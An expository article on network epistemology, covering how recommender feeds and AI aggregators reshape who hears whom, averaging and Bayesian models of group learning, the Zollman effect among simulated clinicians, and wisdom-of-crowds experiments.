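# How recommender systems and AI intermediaries change whether groups reach true beliefs

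## Communication networks, recommenders and group accuracy

Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication among people affects what they believe, and whether discussion brings a group closer to the truth. Economists, philosophers, physicists, psychologists and computer scientists work on it. They rely heavily on mathematical models and simulations because they can't rearrange the friendships in a large population as an experiment, and they check the models against laboratory experiments and platform data where they can. *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a 2025 survey by Zollman, explains one of the field's older results, that perfectly rational people can settle on a false answer together when each sees only part of what the others know.

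Recommender systems, the software that selects which posts, videos or accounts each user of a platform sees, now shape a growing part of the pattern of communication. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Jason Burton attributes our reliance on them to people not having enough attention to read everything. Most platforms favour posts that users are likely to react to, because a reaction shows that the user has stayed on the platform. Burton acknowledges that there is no decisive evidence on whether this helps or hinders people in forming accurate beliefs.

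### A network as a table of attention

Researchers usually describe who hears whom with a table that has one row and one column for each person. The number in Ann's row and Ben's column is the share of her attention, or trust, that she gives to Ben's opinion. Each row adds up to one. A number can be zero, and two people can give each other different weights. For example, Ann may give Ben's opinion a lot of weight while Ben gives hers none. Golub and Jackson (2010) use this table in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* and call it the interaction matrix.

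In a group of a hundred people, the network is a ring if they stand in a circle and each talks only with the neighbour on either side. It is a star if ninety-nine of them talk only with one person in the middle, and a complete network if everyone talks with everyone.

Density is the share of possible links that exist. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs. The complete network links every pair, so its density is 100%, while the ring (100 links) and the star (99 links) each have a density of about 2%. Clustering is the tendency of a person's contacts to talk with each other. In the complete network they all do, and in the ring and the star none do, but the ring gains some clustering if people also talk with the next person along on each side. Centralisation is the degree to which a few members or sources hold most of the influence. It is high in the star and low in the ring, even though the two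 have almost the same number of links.

Homophily is the tendency of people who are alike or already agree to be linked. If fifty Democrats fill one half of the ring and fifty Republicans fill the other, 98 of the 100 links join members of the same party. If Democrats and Republicans alternate around the ring, none of the links do, though the ring's density, clustering and centralisation are the same.

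### How an algorithm changes the table

A people recommender, such as a "who to follow" box, suggests an account that Ann does not yet hear from. If she accepts, the corresponding zero in the table becomes a positive number.

An algorithm can also re-weight people's existing contacts by ranking posts. Users give a good deal of attention to accounts at the top of the feed and almost none to those far down, even though they follow both. Large platforms usually use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by actual or predicted reactions.

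A more drastic change is to insert one source that everyone consults. An AI aggregator, which learns from a population's beliefs and gives everyone in it the same synthesised answer, adds a column to the table with a positive number in every row.

Ranking can shift a lot of attention for reasons unrelated to a post's content. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text in the custom feeds of Bluesky, a social network. The better-ranked copy took 66% of the exposure on average, compared with 50% under an even split between two copies. Under the strictest matching, with copies posted within half an hour of each other, authors new to a feed were 27 percentage points less likely to appear in it at all. The follower network matters too. In the simulations of *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), ranking by popularity among followed accounts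 shifted visibility towards creators who already had many connections, but ranking by popularity across the whole platform did not.

A list of who follows whom is a poor guide to who hears whom. The follower network records subscriptions, while the exposure network records how much of each person's attention goes to each source, so the table should use numbers from the exposure network. The two networks differ even when the feed isn't ranked by interest. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which an account's visibility is proportional to how much it posts. If a user follows one account that posts eight times a day and two that each post once a day, 80% of the user's feed comes from the first account.

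Recommender systems have widened the gap. According to SpaceDaily, a US court found in November 2025 that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts from followed accounts together with posts that a machine-learning system retrieves from elsewhere, according to the documentation released with its code (X, 2026).

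Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, compared ranked and chronological feeds on Twitter. They used data that another team had gathered in February 2023, with two feeds for each user at the same moment, one ranked by engagement and one in reverse-chronological order, so the follower lists were the same in both. Among 376 users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, the centralisation of exposure was 0.24 in the chronological feeds and 0.46 in the ranked ones, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Elon Musk's account, which belongs to the platform's owner, reached 94 users in the chronological feeds and 179 in the ranked ones. The number of distinct accounts that reached at least one user was about 22,900 in the chronological feeds and about 11,800 in the ranked ones.

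Partisan homophily, by contrast, fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on a measure of whether users who saw the same accounts had similar political leanings. Part of that fall may be a by-product of Musk's reach, since any two users who both saw Musk's account count as connected whatever their politics. But Efstratiou and colleagues describe an earlier audit with a consistent result. Automated accounts that ignored Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions built more homogeneous networks than accounts that used them. The feed data cover little more than two weeks and record what the feeds contained, which only approximates what users read.

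### The averaging rule and influence weights

Predicting beliefs from a table of attention requires a rule for how people respond to what they hear. The simplest is the averaging rule, or DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person starts with a numerical belief and, in each round, replaces it with a weighted average of the beliefs they see, using their own row of the table as the weights. If T is the table and p(t) is the list of beliefs after t rounds, then p(t) = T p(t−1). People who follow this rule never correct for hearing the same information twice by different routes, and Zollman reports the same failing in experimental subjects.

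The group converges on a single belief if everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of attention and beliefs do not cycle forever. Cycling is impossible if at least one person keeps some weight on their own opinion. The final belief is a weighted average of the members' initial beliefs, and a member's influence weight is the weight their initial belief gets in that average. It equals the sum, over everyone who listens to that member, of the listener's own influence weight multiplied by the attention they give the member. In symbols, s = sT.

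Golub and Jackson give an example with three people. Ann splits her attention evenly between Ben and Cal, Ben listens only to Ann, and Cal listens only to Ben. Only Ben listens to Ann, and he gives her all his attention, so her influence equals his. Only Ann listens to Cal, and she gives him half her attention, so his influence is half of hers. Since the weights must add up to one, they are 2/5 for Ann, 2/5 for Ben and 1/5 for Cal. If their beliefs start at 80, 60 and 40, they move to 50, 80 and 60 after the first round and eventually settle on 64, compared with a simple average of 60 at the start. Golub (2025) points out in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that a person can be influential without a large audience, because a single link from a highly central person can be enough.

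If links are mutual and people weigh all their contacts equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts. We can calculate this for the hundred people above by counting each person's own opinion as one contact. The last column of the table gives the number of independent estimates whose simple average would be as accurate as the group's final belief, if everyone starts with an unbiased and equally good guess.

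| Network of 100 people | Density | Clustering | Largest influence weight | Worth how many independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2% | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| Ring with links to the next two people on each side | 4% | 0.5 | 1% | 100 |
| Star | 2% | 0 | 34% | 8.5 |
| Complete network | 100% | 1 | 1% | 100 |

Fast agreement is no sign of a true answer. In the star, disagreement roughly halves with every round, but more than nine-tenths of what the members know is lost. The complete network agrees after one round. In the ring, the most persistent disagreements take more than 500 rounds to halve, yet the final belief is as good as the complete network's. Golub and Jackson prove more generally that, as a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero, regardless of how quickly the group agrees. The star fails this condition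 because its centre keeps about a third of the influence however many people join.

A source that everyone consults can be worse for group accuracy than a star network. Suppose the source never revises its answer and each person gives that answer 5% of the weight when updating their belief. Under the averaging rule, the group closes half the remaining distance to the source's answer about every fourteen rounds, and the source eventually has all the influence.

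Groups can fail to reach the truth even when their members reason better than by simple averaging. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, simulated a hundred agents who each held one piece of evidence of known quality, passed on their best evidence honestly and updated by Bayes' rule, the correct formula for revising a probability. When agents met without regard to opinion and could share a lot at each meeting, they converged on the truth. When they could share just as much but mostly met agents who already agreed with them, they split into opposed camps, because those whose first evidence happened to mislead them collected more misleading evidence. Even in the worst conditions, sharing still helped on average, but much less than it could have.

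### Error and diversity

Accuracy itself has two meanings for a group. Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average belief and the truth. Average individual error is the mean of the members' own squared distances from the truth. An identity connects them:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the mean squared error of its members' estimates minus their diversity. Diversity here means variance, the mean squared distance between each belief and the group's average. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* (Hong, Lamberson and Page, 2021) uses this identity, calling it the diversity prediction theorem. For example, suppose three people estimate 40, 60 and 80 when the truth is 50. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, with a mean of 366.7. The squared distances from their average of 60 are 400, 0 and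 400, with a mean of 266.7. Subtracting 266.7 from 366.7 gives 100, which is the squared error of the average estimate.

*The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* and *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) both warn against concluding from this identity that more diversity means less error, because a change in diversity usually changes the individual errors too. If the estimate of 80 is raised to 100, diversity rises from 266.7 to 622.2, but average individual error rises by more, to 900, and collective error goes from 100 to 277.8. The identity guarantees only that the average belief does at least as well as the members do on average.

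Its more useful consequence is that conversation can make a group's average less accurate while making its members more accurate on average. Ann, Ben and Cal began with these same three estimates, and talking brought them all to 64. Their collective error rose from 100 to 196, while their average individual error fell from 366.7 to 196. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, state that in general the change in individual error equals the change in collective error plus the change in variance. If people end in full agreement, individual error rises only when collective error has grown by more than the initial variance. For these three, that means a consensus above 69 or below 31.

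Pilgrim and Becker calculate the shift in the average belief by multiplying three quantities: the standard deviation of the initial beliefs, the centralisation of influence (the standard deviation of the influence weights divided by their mean), and the correlation between influence and initial belief. For Ann, Ben and Cal, the shift is 16.3 × 0.283 × 0.866, or 4, which moves the average from 60 to 64. The average does not move if everyone has equal influence or if influence is uncorrelated with initial belief. When influence is centralised, the outcome depends on who is at the centre. If Ann had started at 40 and Cal at 80, the same network would have settled on 56 and cut the collective error to 36.

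Evidence from real groups is consistent with this. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published papers, where each trial was one group doing one estimation task, and found that variance fell in 90% of them. In decentralised groups, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average got worse. In centralised groups whose average got worse, members who revised did no better than chance. A study that reports only individual improvement can therefore miss damage to the group's average, which matters when someone uses that average as a forecast or a vote.

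### The kind of question matters

All of the above concerns *pooling estimates*, where people already hold the relevant information and only have to combine it. In models, if everyone is equally reliable, the best networks are those in which everyone has the same number of contacts. If some people are better informed, they should have more contacts. Experimental results do not always match these models. Zollman cites an experiment in which a network of mostly local links with a few shortcuts beat the complete network, although by the averaging rule the complete network should be among the best.

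*Choosing between options by trial* is a different problem, because people's beliefs determine what evidence they gather next. Doctors who give up on a treatment stop learning about it. If early bad luck makes a good treatment look poor and the news reaches every doctor at once, all of them may abandon it permanently. Transient diversity helps prevent this. It is variety in beliefs or methods that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives, then gives way to agreement. Sparse networks can provide it, and in certain models they settle on the better option more often than complete networks do, a result known as the Zollman effect. However, they learn more slowly, and their advantage disappears on easy problems.

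*Searching among many solutions* poses a similar difficulty on a larger scale. There may be hundreds of possible designs or methods, most of them mediocre. If all members of a group copy the best one found so far, the group can get stuck on it and leave better ones untried.

When people *act in sequence*, they see what others chose but not why. Zollman illustrates this with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles, then announces a guess about the bag. If the first three people announce red, a fourth who has drawn two blues and a red should still say red, and so should everyone after that. Later announcements therefore reveal almost nothing about what people drew. Although each person does better by hearing the others, the group as a whole does worse.

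Zollman concludes that there is no simple relationship between network structure and belief, and that even the question of whether more connections are good or bad has no unequivocal answer. When news spreads, for example, clustering slows down an idea that people accept the first time they hear it, but speeds up an idea that they accept only after hearing it from several contacts. Faster spread is good or bad depending on whether the idea is true. However, Zollman finds that models and experiments give robust answers once the kind of question and a few other particulars are fixed.

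## Clinicians choosing between two treatments: when fewer links help

In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of people who learn about their options by trying them. The Zollman effect comes from Zollman (2007), which used a version of this model to study how scientists should share their results. Much of the later debate is about how often real communities resemble the simulated ones.

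### The model

Suppose a group of clinicians can treat a disease with either of two drugs. They all know that drug A works half the time. Drug B is new, and they don't know whether it works slightly more or slightly less than half the time. In fact, it works slightly more.

In the simulations, each clinician starts with a random credence, a number between 0 and 1 that measures their confidence that B is better. In every round, clinicians with a credence above 0.5 give B to all their patients and the others give A, so nobody tries a drug just to learn about it. Every clinician then uses Bayes' rule to update their credence on their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.

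The revision is easiest to follow in terms of odds, which are the credence divided by one minus the credence. Suppose B's possible success rates are 0.5 + e and 0.5 − e. When a clinician sees the results of n patients on B, of whom k recovered, Bayes' rule multiplies the clinician's odds on B by

((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2k − n)

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Results from A don't enter the formula, because everyone already knows how well A works.

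A community that is too pessimistic about B can therefore stay wrong forever. Once no credence is above 0.5, nobody prescribes B, so no new results arrive and no credence changes. A community that uses B keeps producing evidence about it. Zollman's simulations run until everyone uses A or everyone is almost certain that B is better.

In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman let the clinicians consider every possible success rate. Two numbers, α and β, describe what a clinician believes about a drug, and the expected success rate is α/(α + β). Both numbers start between 0 and 4, as if the clinician had already seen a handful of patients. Each success then adds one to α, and each failure adds one to β. The trap is the same, because a drug that nobody prescribes produces no successes or failures.

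### A run of bad luck

Suppose B's success rate is either 0.51 or 0.49. Ten clinicians all start with a credence of 0.55 that it is 0.51, and each gives B to ten patients. Only 44 of the 100 patients recover. Even if the true rate is 0.51, a result this bad or worse happens about one time in ten.

In a complete network, everyone sees all 100 results. There were 12 more failures than successes, so the odds on B are multiplied by (0.49/0.51)^12, or about 0.62. A credence of 0.55 (odds of 1.22) therefore falls to 0.43 (odds of 0.76). All ten clinicians switch to A at once, and nobody tries B again. The same would happen if all their starting credences were below about 0.62. A single colleague who started at 0.65 would have kept trying B.

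Suppose the same clinicians are arranged in a ring and their successes, in order around it, are 3, 5, 4, 4, 6, 5, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Each clinician sees 30 results. Three see only 12 successes each, so their credence drops to about 0.49 and they switch to A. The other seven see between 13 and 15 successes and stay above 0.5. In the next round these seven give B to another 70 patients, and each of the three who switched has at least one neighbour whose results could bring their credence back above 0.5.

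Zollman simulated groups of three to ten in a ring, a complete network and a wheel, which is a ring plus a central member linked to everyone. He also tried every possible network of six people. Groups with more links settled faster but were less likely to settle on B. The 2010 paper attributes the advantage of sparse networks to transient diversity, and shows that strong starting beliefs can also produce this diversity, because clinicians who are sure of B take longer to give up on it. Concept Cartography's online glossary entry *transient diversity* quotes Zollman's warning that combining sparse networks with strong starting beliefs makes the diversity "too stable" and leaves the group worse off than either would alone.

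### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman's original simulations set B's success rate at 0.501, or one extra recovery per thousand patients. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied this rate from 0.501 to 0.7, group size from 4 to 100, and the number of patients per clinician per round from 1 into the thousands. It ran each combination at least 10,000 times and measured the Zollman effect as the ring's success rate minus the complete network's.

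With ten clinicians and 1,000 patients each per round, the effect was less than 2 percentage points once B's success rate reached 0.51, and it was gone at 0.525. The middle column below helps explain why. It gives the calculated chance that the first round misleads everyone in a complete network if all ten clinicians begin by testing B.

| B's success rate | Chance that the first 10,000 results favour A | Advantage of the ring in the simulations |
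|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 42% | Largest of the three |
| 0.51 | 2% | Less than 2 percentage points |
| 0.525 | Less than one in a million | None |

Fewer patients per round make the effect stronger, because small batches of results are misleading more often. Larger groups make it weaker. In a complete network, everyone sees the same results, so the last person to give up on B is whoever believed in it most at the start. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the evidence ever favours a false hypothesis by K to 1 is at most 1/K. If the starting credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that a complete network of N clinicians abandons B is therefore at most about 1/(N − 1), which is 11% for ten clinicians and 1% for a hundred.

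In simulations with 100 clinicians and a success probability of 0.501 for B, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977. If a tenth of the clinicians in the ring were still prescribing A during those extra rounds, the community would then have to keep using its chosen drug for more than 22,000 rounds before the ring's higher success rate made up for the patients who got the worse drug.

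Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network beat the ring in this model, but in most of the settings they tried, the two did equally well and the ring was slower. Sparsity helped only where learning was difficult. Without rejecting the effect, they argue that it deserves less confidence than a result that holds almost everywhere, because nobody knows which real communities fall in the small region where it occurs.

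Zollman originally wrote that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same at any setting, but accepts in the 2025 survey that diversity has little value in easy problems, which individuals are likely to solve by themselves. That leaves open how many important questions are hard enough for diversity to have much value. In medicine, a difference of one recovery per thousand would be hard to detect, but it would also matter less to each patient than a larger difference.

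### Keeping both drugs in use without hiding results

Cutting links between clinicians is an odd remedy, because it withholds data from people who already have too little. Rosenstock and colleagues argue that clinicians could instead avoid abandoning B too early by being more stubborn, continuing to try both drugs, or demanding more evidence before reaching a verdict. Each of these would let everyone use all the available results.

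The calculation above shows how strong such protection can be. If one member of a complete network starts out 99.9% confident in B, the group has at most about a one in a thousand chance of abandoning it. A shared standard of evidence also works. If the clinicians all try B and agree to continue until the pooled results favour A by 20 to 1, they will wrongly drop B at most 5% of the time, whatever they believed beforehand. However, if B really is worse, more patients will receive it before the clinicians stop.

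In the later paper *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compare density, community size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods and weak ties, and find that reducing connectivity is only one of five ways to avoid settling too early. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that slow-changing habits, errors in communication and sparse networks often help groups because they all preserve different solutions for longer.

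In a 2024 model, Gabriel and O'Connor found that moderate confirmation bias, a tendency to dismiss unwelcome evidence, often improved group learning, while a strong bias could split the group permanently. They return to the model in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026) and note that people with this bias are more dogmatic because they respond less to evidence against their beliefs.

Transient diversity doesn't fully explain success, however. In some models of scientific inquiry with different assumptions, more diverse groups do better only under particular conditions. Zollman also points out that the mechanisms that preserve diversity usually delay agreement, and that some tend to polarise a community.

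### Exploring, or leaving it to others

The clinicians in the original model always prescribe the drug they think is better. In Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman's (2016) version, each of eight agents took the action with the better average record so far, but had a small probability of trying the other. The worse action always yielded 0. The better action yielded 1 on average, but its results varied so much (standard deviation 9) that it often looked worse.

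Agents in the ring earned more on average than those in the complete network when they rarely explored, but less when they explored often. This makes sense because agents who keep trying both actions don't need sparse links to protect them from a run of bad luck, and they gain from seeing more results. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with exploration rates of 5% and 35%. The ring did better at the low rate and the complete network at the high rate, and both advantages shrank as the better action became easier to recognise.

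Random error can also make extra links useful. Zhang and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate*, study agents who gain by matching their neighbours and whose choices are somewhat random. They prove that the probability of agreeing on the correct action rises with the number of links. For a given total, it is highest when everyone has the same number of links. Unlike the clinicians, these agents are trying to coordinate and don't gather evidence.

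Exploring is useful to the group, but as Zollman explains, the explorer risks using an inferior option while the whole group gets the information. People may therefore explore too little, and better communication can make this worse.

Manso and Pourbabaee (2026), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, analyze this for people who think ahead. In their simplest case, two people each choose between a safe and a risky action, may then see each other's result, and choose once more. To put numbers in their formula, suppose the safe action yields 0, while the risky one yields 1 if it succeeds and -0.5 if it fails. The risky action succeeds half the time if it is good and never if it is bad. Both people give the two periods equal weight.

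Someone who ignored the future would try the risky option only if they were at least 67% confident that it was good. Two people who think ahead but can't see each other's results both try it above 57%, because they value what they will learn. If they always see each other's results, both try it only above 62%. Between 57% and 62%, one tries it and the other waits for the result.

So connectivity reduces experimentation here even though nobody has misread any evidence, but fewer links wouldn't necessarily make people better off. In the two-person case, their total benefit rises with connectivity, except that it drops suddenly when a better connection causes one of them to stop experimenting. In large random networks these drops vanish, and adding links raises the average benefit or leaves it unchanged. Manso and Pourbabaee contrast this with earlier work by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024),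 in which the benefit peaks at an intermediate density of links.

### Conformity, distrust and selective evidence

Clinicians may also care about fitting in. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) added a reward for doing what one's neighbours did in the previous round. A clinician adds k(a − b) to the expected success rate of treatment A and k(b − a) to that of treatment B, where a and b are the numbers of neighbours who used A and B in that round, and k is the strength of the wish to conform.

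This makes the number of links very important. In a complete network of ten with k = 0.1, a clinician might see six colleagues using A and three using B. Conformity then gives A an advantage of 0.6, far more than a true difference of 0.05 between the drugs. In a ring, a clinician on the border between a group of A users and a group of B users has one neighbour of each kind, so the pressures cancel out and the clinician chooses based on the evidence.

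In random networks of ten people, with B succeeding 55% of the time, everyone ended up using B in 96% of runs when conformity was negligible and in 55% when k was 0.1. At that higher level, the ring succeeded in 87% of runs and the wheel in 57%. The person in the middle of the wheel has the most influence on others and is also under the most pressure from them. The ring's advantage here therefore comes from shielding people from social pressure, whereas in Zollman's original model it comes from shielding them from misleading data.

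Conformity can also lead people to act against their beliefs. Weatherall and O'Connor cite Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician who knew that variolation, an early form of smallpox inoculation, worked but hesitated to perform it in front of his English colleagues. A clinician who privately favours B but prescribes A gives others no evidence about B. When two tightly knit groups had only one link between them, strong conformity left them using different drugs in a quarter to a half of simulation runs.

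Strong conformity could improve results in only one case, when the network was complete and clinicians sometimes acted on their own beliefs regardless of their neighbours. Conformity then slowed agreement enough for minority views to survive and be tested.

Distrust can divide a community even when everyone hears from everyone else. In *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017), clinicians discount evidence from colleagues whose credences differ from their own, and a multiplier m sets how quickly trust falls with that difference. If m is 2, they ignore anyone whose credence is more than 0.5 away. A small gap can grow into a permanent one. Suppose one clinician starts with a credence of 0.6 that B is better, another starts at 0.3, and the results favour B. The optimist may rise to 0.88 while the sceptic, who discounts the data, reaches only 0.45. Both have moved in the right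 direction, but the gap has widened from 0.3 to 0.43, so the sceptic will give the next results even less weight.

O'Connor and Weatherall used only complete networks, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Across all their settings, 40% of runs ended in agreement on B, 10% in agreement on A and 50% in polarisation. The exact shares depend on the settings chosen, but without distrust none of the runs would have polarised. Adding links can't help here because the sceptics already see all the evidence but give it no weight.

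Milder distrust slows agreement. *Ignorance in Social Networks* reports simulations with distrust set at m = 1, a level at which permanent polarisation is impossible. With 16 clinicians each treating 16 patients per round, and a success rate of 0.501 for B, runs that ended in agreement on B took 14,649 rounds on average, compared with 5,121 under full trust.

All the clinicians so far report their results honestly. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner (2015) added agents who only want to win the community over to their own view, and found that more connected networks did better. This is probably because people with many honest contacts have more evidence to set against the biased reports. Someone who wants to keep clinicians on A doesn't have to invent results. If B's true success rate is 0.51, about 35% of ten-patient trials and about 25% of thousand-patient trials will still show more failures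 than successes. Passing on only those trials is enough to mislead anyone who takes them for a fair sample. Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, cite earlier simulations in which a small percentage of propagandists could completely sabotage a community's learning.

### Larger and more realistic networks

Most of these results come from small groups with fixed links. Michalski and colleagues ran Zollman's model on a changing network built from university students' phone calls and text messages. A link faded after three days unless the students were in contact again. On average the network had 148 students and 157 links, a density of about 1.4%. For comparison, they simulated several fixed networks of the same size.

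Only the complete network ever agreed on the worse option, and only in isolated cases on the harder problems. This is a weak Zollman effect, as we would expect in a group this large. The student network was less likely than most of the fixed networks to reach full agreement on the better option, because small clusters lost contact with the rest and got stuck on the worse one. Its largest connected part did better than the whole. The student network needed nearly 1,500 rounds even on the easiest problem. Going by this one dataset, real contact networks may already be too sparse, at least when people learn only from those they talk to.

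Networks with about the same density can also differ in how fast they reach agreement. *Ignorance in Social Networks* compares networks of 64 clinicians that all have a density of about 3%. The star took 68,818 rounds on average to agree on B, the ring about 109,000, and two types of irregular network about 120,000 each. The star was the least accurate network in the averaging model, but here the clinician in the middle collects fresh evidence from everyone, which is an advantage, at least for speed.

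What people tell each other also matters. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulate sixteen scientists who each consider two rival theories of combustion, one based on oxygen and the other on phlogiston, a substance that burning was once thought to release. Half of the scientists observe how much gas a burning material takes up, which both theories predict equally well. The other half observe the change in its mass, which favours oxygen. When the scientists share only what each theory leads them to expect, the gas observers come to favour phlogiston. When they also share how strongly they support each theory, both groups come to favour oxygen.

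In another of their simulations, on a complete network, the evidence first supported phlogiston and then oxygen. The scientists switched to oxygen, but slowly. Unlike the clinicians, they kept receiving relevant observations whichever theory they preferred, so an early mistake didn't cut off the evidence that could correct it.

Several other papers from 2026 also find that the best structure depends on the task. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) argues that the advantages of sparse and dense networks come from a single trade-off, and that the information available to people determines which kind of network does better. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of groups that include both people and AI, similarly argues that the best structure depends on whether exploring or converging works better for the task. In the simulated societies of *Collective Intelligence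 or Collective Error?* (2026), accuracy improved under all five communication structures, with the largest gains in fully connected and hierarchical groups and more gradual improvement in ring and sparse groups.

### What a recommender would have to change

A recommender that concentrates attention could push a large community into the region where fewer links help. Suppose 100 clinicians all follow one another, but their feeds show everyone the results of the same ten. Those ten see only each other's results, so they behave like a complete network of ten. Their risk of wrongly abandoning B is at most 11%, compared with 1% if everyone saw all the results. Some of the other ninety might go on prescribing B, but nobody else would see how their patients did. Efstratiou and colleagues found a shift in this direction on Twitter, where the ranked feeds they studied were more centralised than the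 chronological ones. Their data don't concern people testing treatments, however.

If surprising results attract more reactions, ranking by engagement could do further damage by showing clinicians an unrepresentative selection of honest trials, much as a propagandist would. Following more people wouldn't correct this if the same ranking filtered all of their posts.

To move a community out of the region, a recommender could show the combined results of all clinicians instead of a few individual reports, or hold back early results until enough patients had taken the drug. It could also connect isolated groups like those in the student network. If most people had given up on B, it could draw attention to the few who were still testing it. None of this would help once everyone had stopped testing B, because there would be no new results to show.

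A recommender could instead use sparsity by showing people different results at first and everything later. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* cites a related 2002 study by Sgroi of people who act in sequence, which found that preventing some "guinea pigs" from seeing earlier choices can help those who come after them. But the recommender would need to know that the options were close and that the evidence depended on what its users chose to try. On an easy question, withholding results would only slow users down. The recommender would also have to avoid separating people by opinion, because that could combine limited information with strong beliefs, and Zollman found that this combination makes disagreement last too long.

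To decide when to show everyone everything, the recommender would have to track how many patients had taken each drug and whether anyone was still prescribing the less popular one. It couldn't go by how far people agreed, because ten clinicians who have abandoned B after a hundred patients already agree completely.

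## Groups estimating a quantity: the effect of central members

Unlike the clinicians, who could learn about drug B only by prescribing it, people who guess how many sweets are in a jar, or what share of Sweden is farmland, just have to pool what they already know. If their errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, they largely cancel out in the average, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds.

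Fewer links have no experiments to protect here. The main risk is that the group gives a few people's guesses too much weight.

### One heavy weight is enough

Suppose the members' first guesses are independent, equally good and right on average, with variance v. Under the averaging rule, the group settles on a weighted average of these guesses, with an expected collective error of

v × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

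where s₁ to sₙ are the influence weights. Call the largest of them m. Because the weights add up to one, the sum of their squares is at most m and at least m². As the group grows, its error therefore vanishes if m shrinks towards zero, and only then. This is the reasoning behind Golub and Jackson's condition, which they also prove for guesses of unequal quality.

The table shows the typical error of the final belief when individual guesses have a standard deviation of 20 and each person gives equal weight to their own estimate and each contact's.

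| Group size | Ring | Complete network | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 6.7 |

The central member of a star network keeps a third of the influence however large the group is, so even a million people in a star produce an estimate no more accurate than the average of nine independent guesses. The ring and the complete network are equally accurate at every size, so in theory density itself does little harm. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, likewise names centralisation as the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

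Golub and Jackson explain why Bala and Goyal's model of learning by trial behaves differently from a pooling task. In Bala and Goyal's model, one person who stubbornly keeps using a good option will eventually show the neighbours how well it works, and the news can spread through any connected network. In a pooling task, each person starts with one noisy guess and gathers no further evidence. Even an excellent guess soon gets mixed with the others, in proportions determined by the network.

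A person's influence also depends on how much attention they give back to others. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, each follower gives a share f of their attention to a leader and keeps the rest for their own opinion, while the leader gives a share d to all the followers together. The leader's influence weight is f/(f + d), regardless of the number of followers. If the two shares are equal, whether at 10% or 1%, the leader has half the influence. If f is 1% and d is 90%, the leader's influence falls to about 1%.

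Indirect attention also adds to a person's influence. Suppose people stand in a long line and each gives 80% of their attention to the person in front and 20% to the person behind. The person at the front, who has nobody in front of them, gives the 80% to their own opinion. That person has 75% of the influence, even though only one other person listens to them directly.

Golub and Jackson extend the result from single leaders to small groups. If everyone else gives a fixed share of their attention to a group that stays small as the population grows, the population won't converge on the truth. It can reach the truth if its communities have different leaders and enough links between them.

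All this assumes that everyone starts with a guess. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers people who start with no information and adopt the views that reach them. Each informed person's weight then depends largely on how many others are closer to them than to any other informed person. For example, a ring of 100 people might have only four who are informed, three side by side and the fourth on the opposite side. The fourth gets about 49% of the weight, the outer two of the three get about 25% each, and the one between them gets 1%. The group nearly loses one of its four pieces of information, even though everyone has the same number of contacts.

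### What happened when people saw each other's guesses

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested 144 students in Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with each other.

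Most guesses were too low, but a few were enormous. The true population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre, while the students' first guesses had a median of 130 and a mean of 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the logarithms of the guesses to measure diversity and collective error, so that a few huge guesses would not dominate the results.

Seeing others' estimates sharply reduced the diversity of the students' estimates but barely changed their collective error. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range. In a group of twelve, a range built outward from the middle estimates had to include about one more estimate on each side to contain the truth than in the control condition. The students nevertheless became more confident.

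Since diversity fell and collective error stayed about the same, the students' own errors must have fallen on average. The result is therefore less bleak for them than for someone who wants to use their average. The experiment also can't be used to compare networks, because everyone in a group saw the same information.

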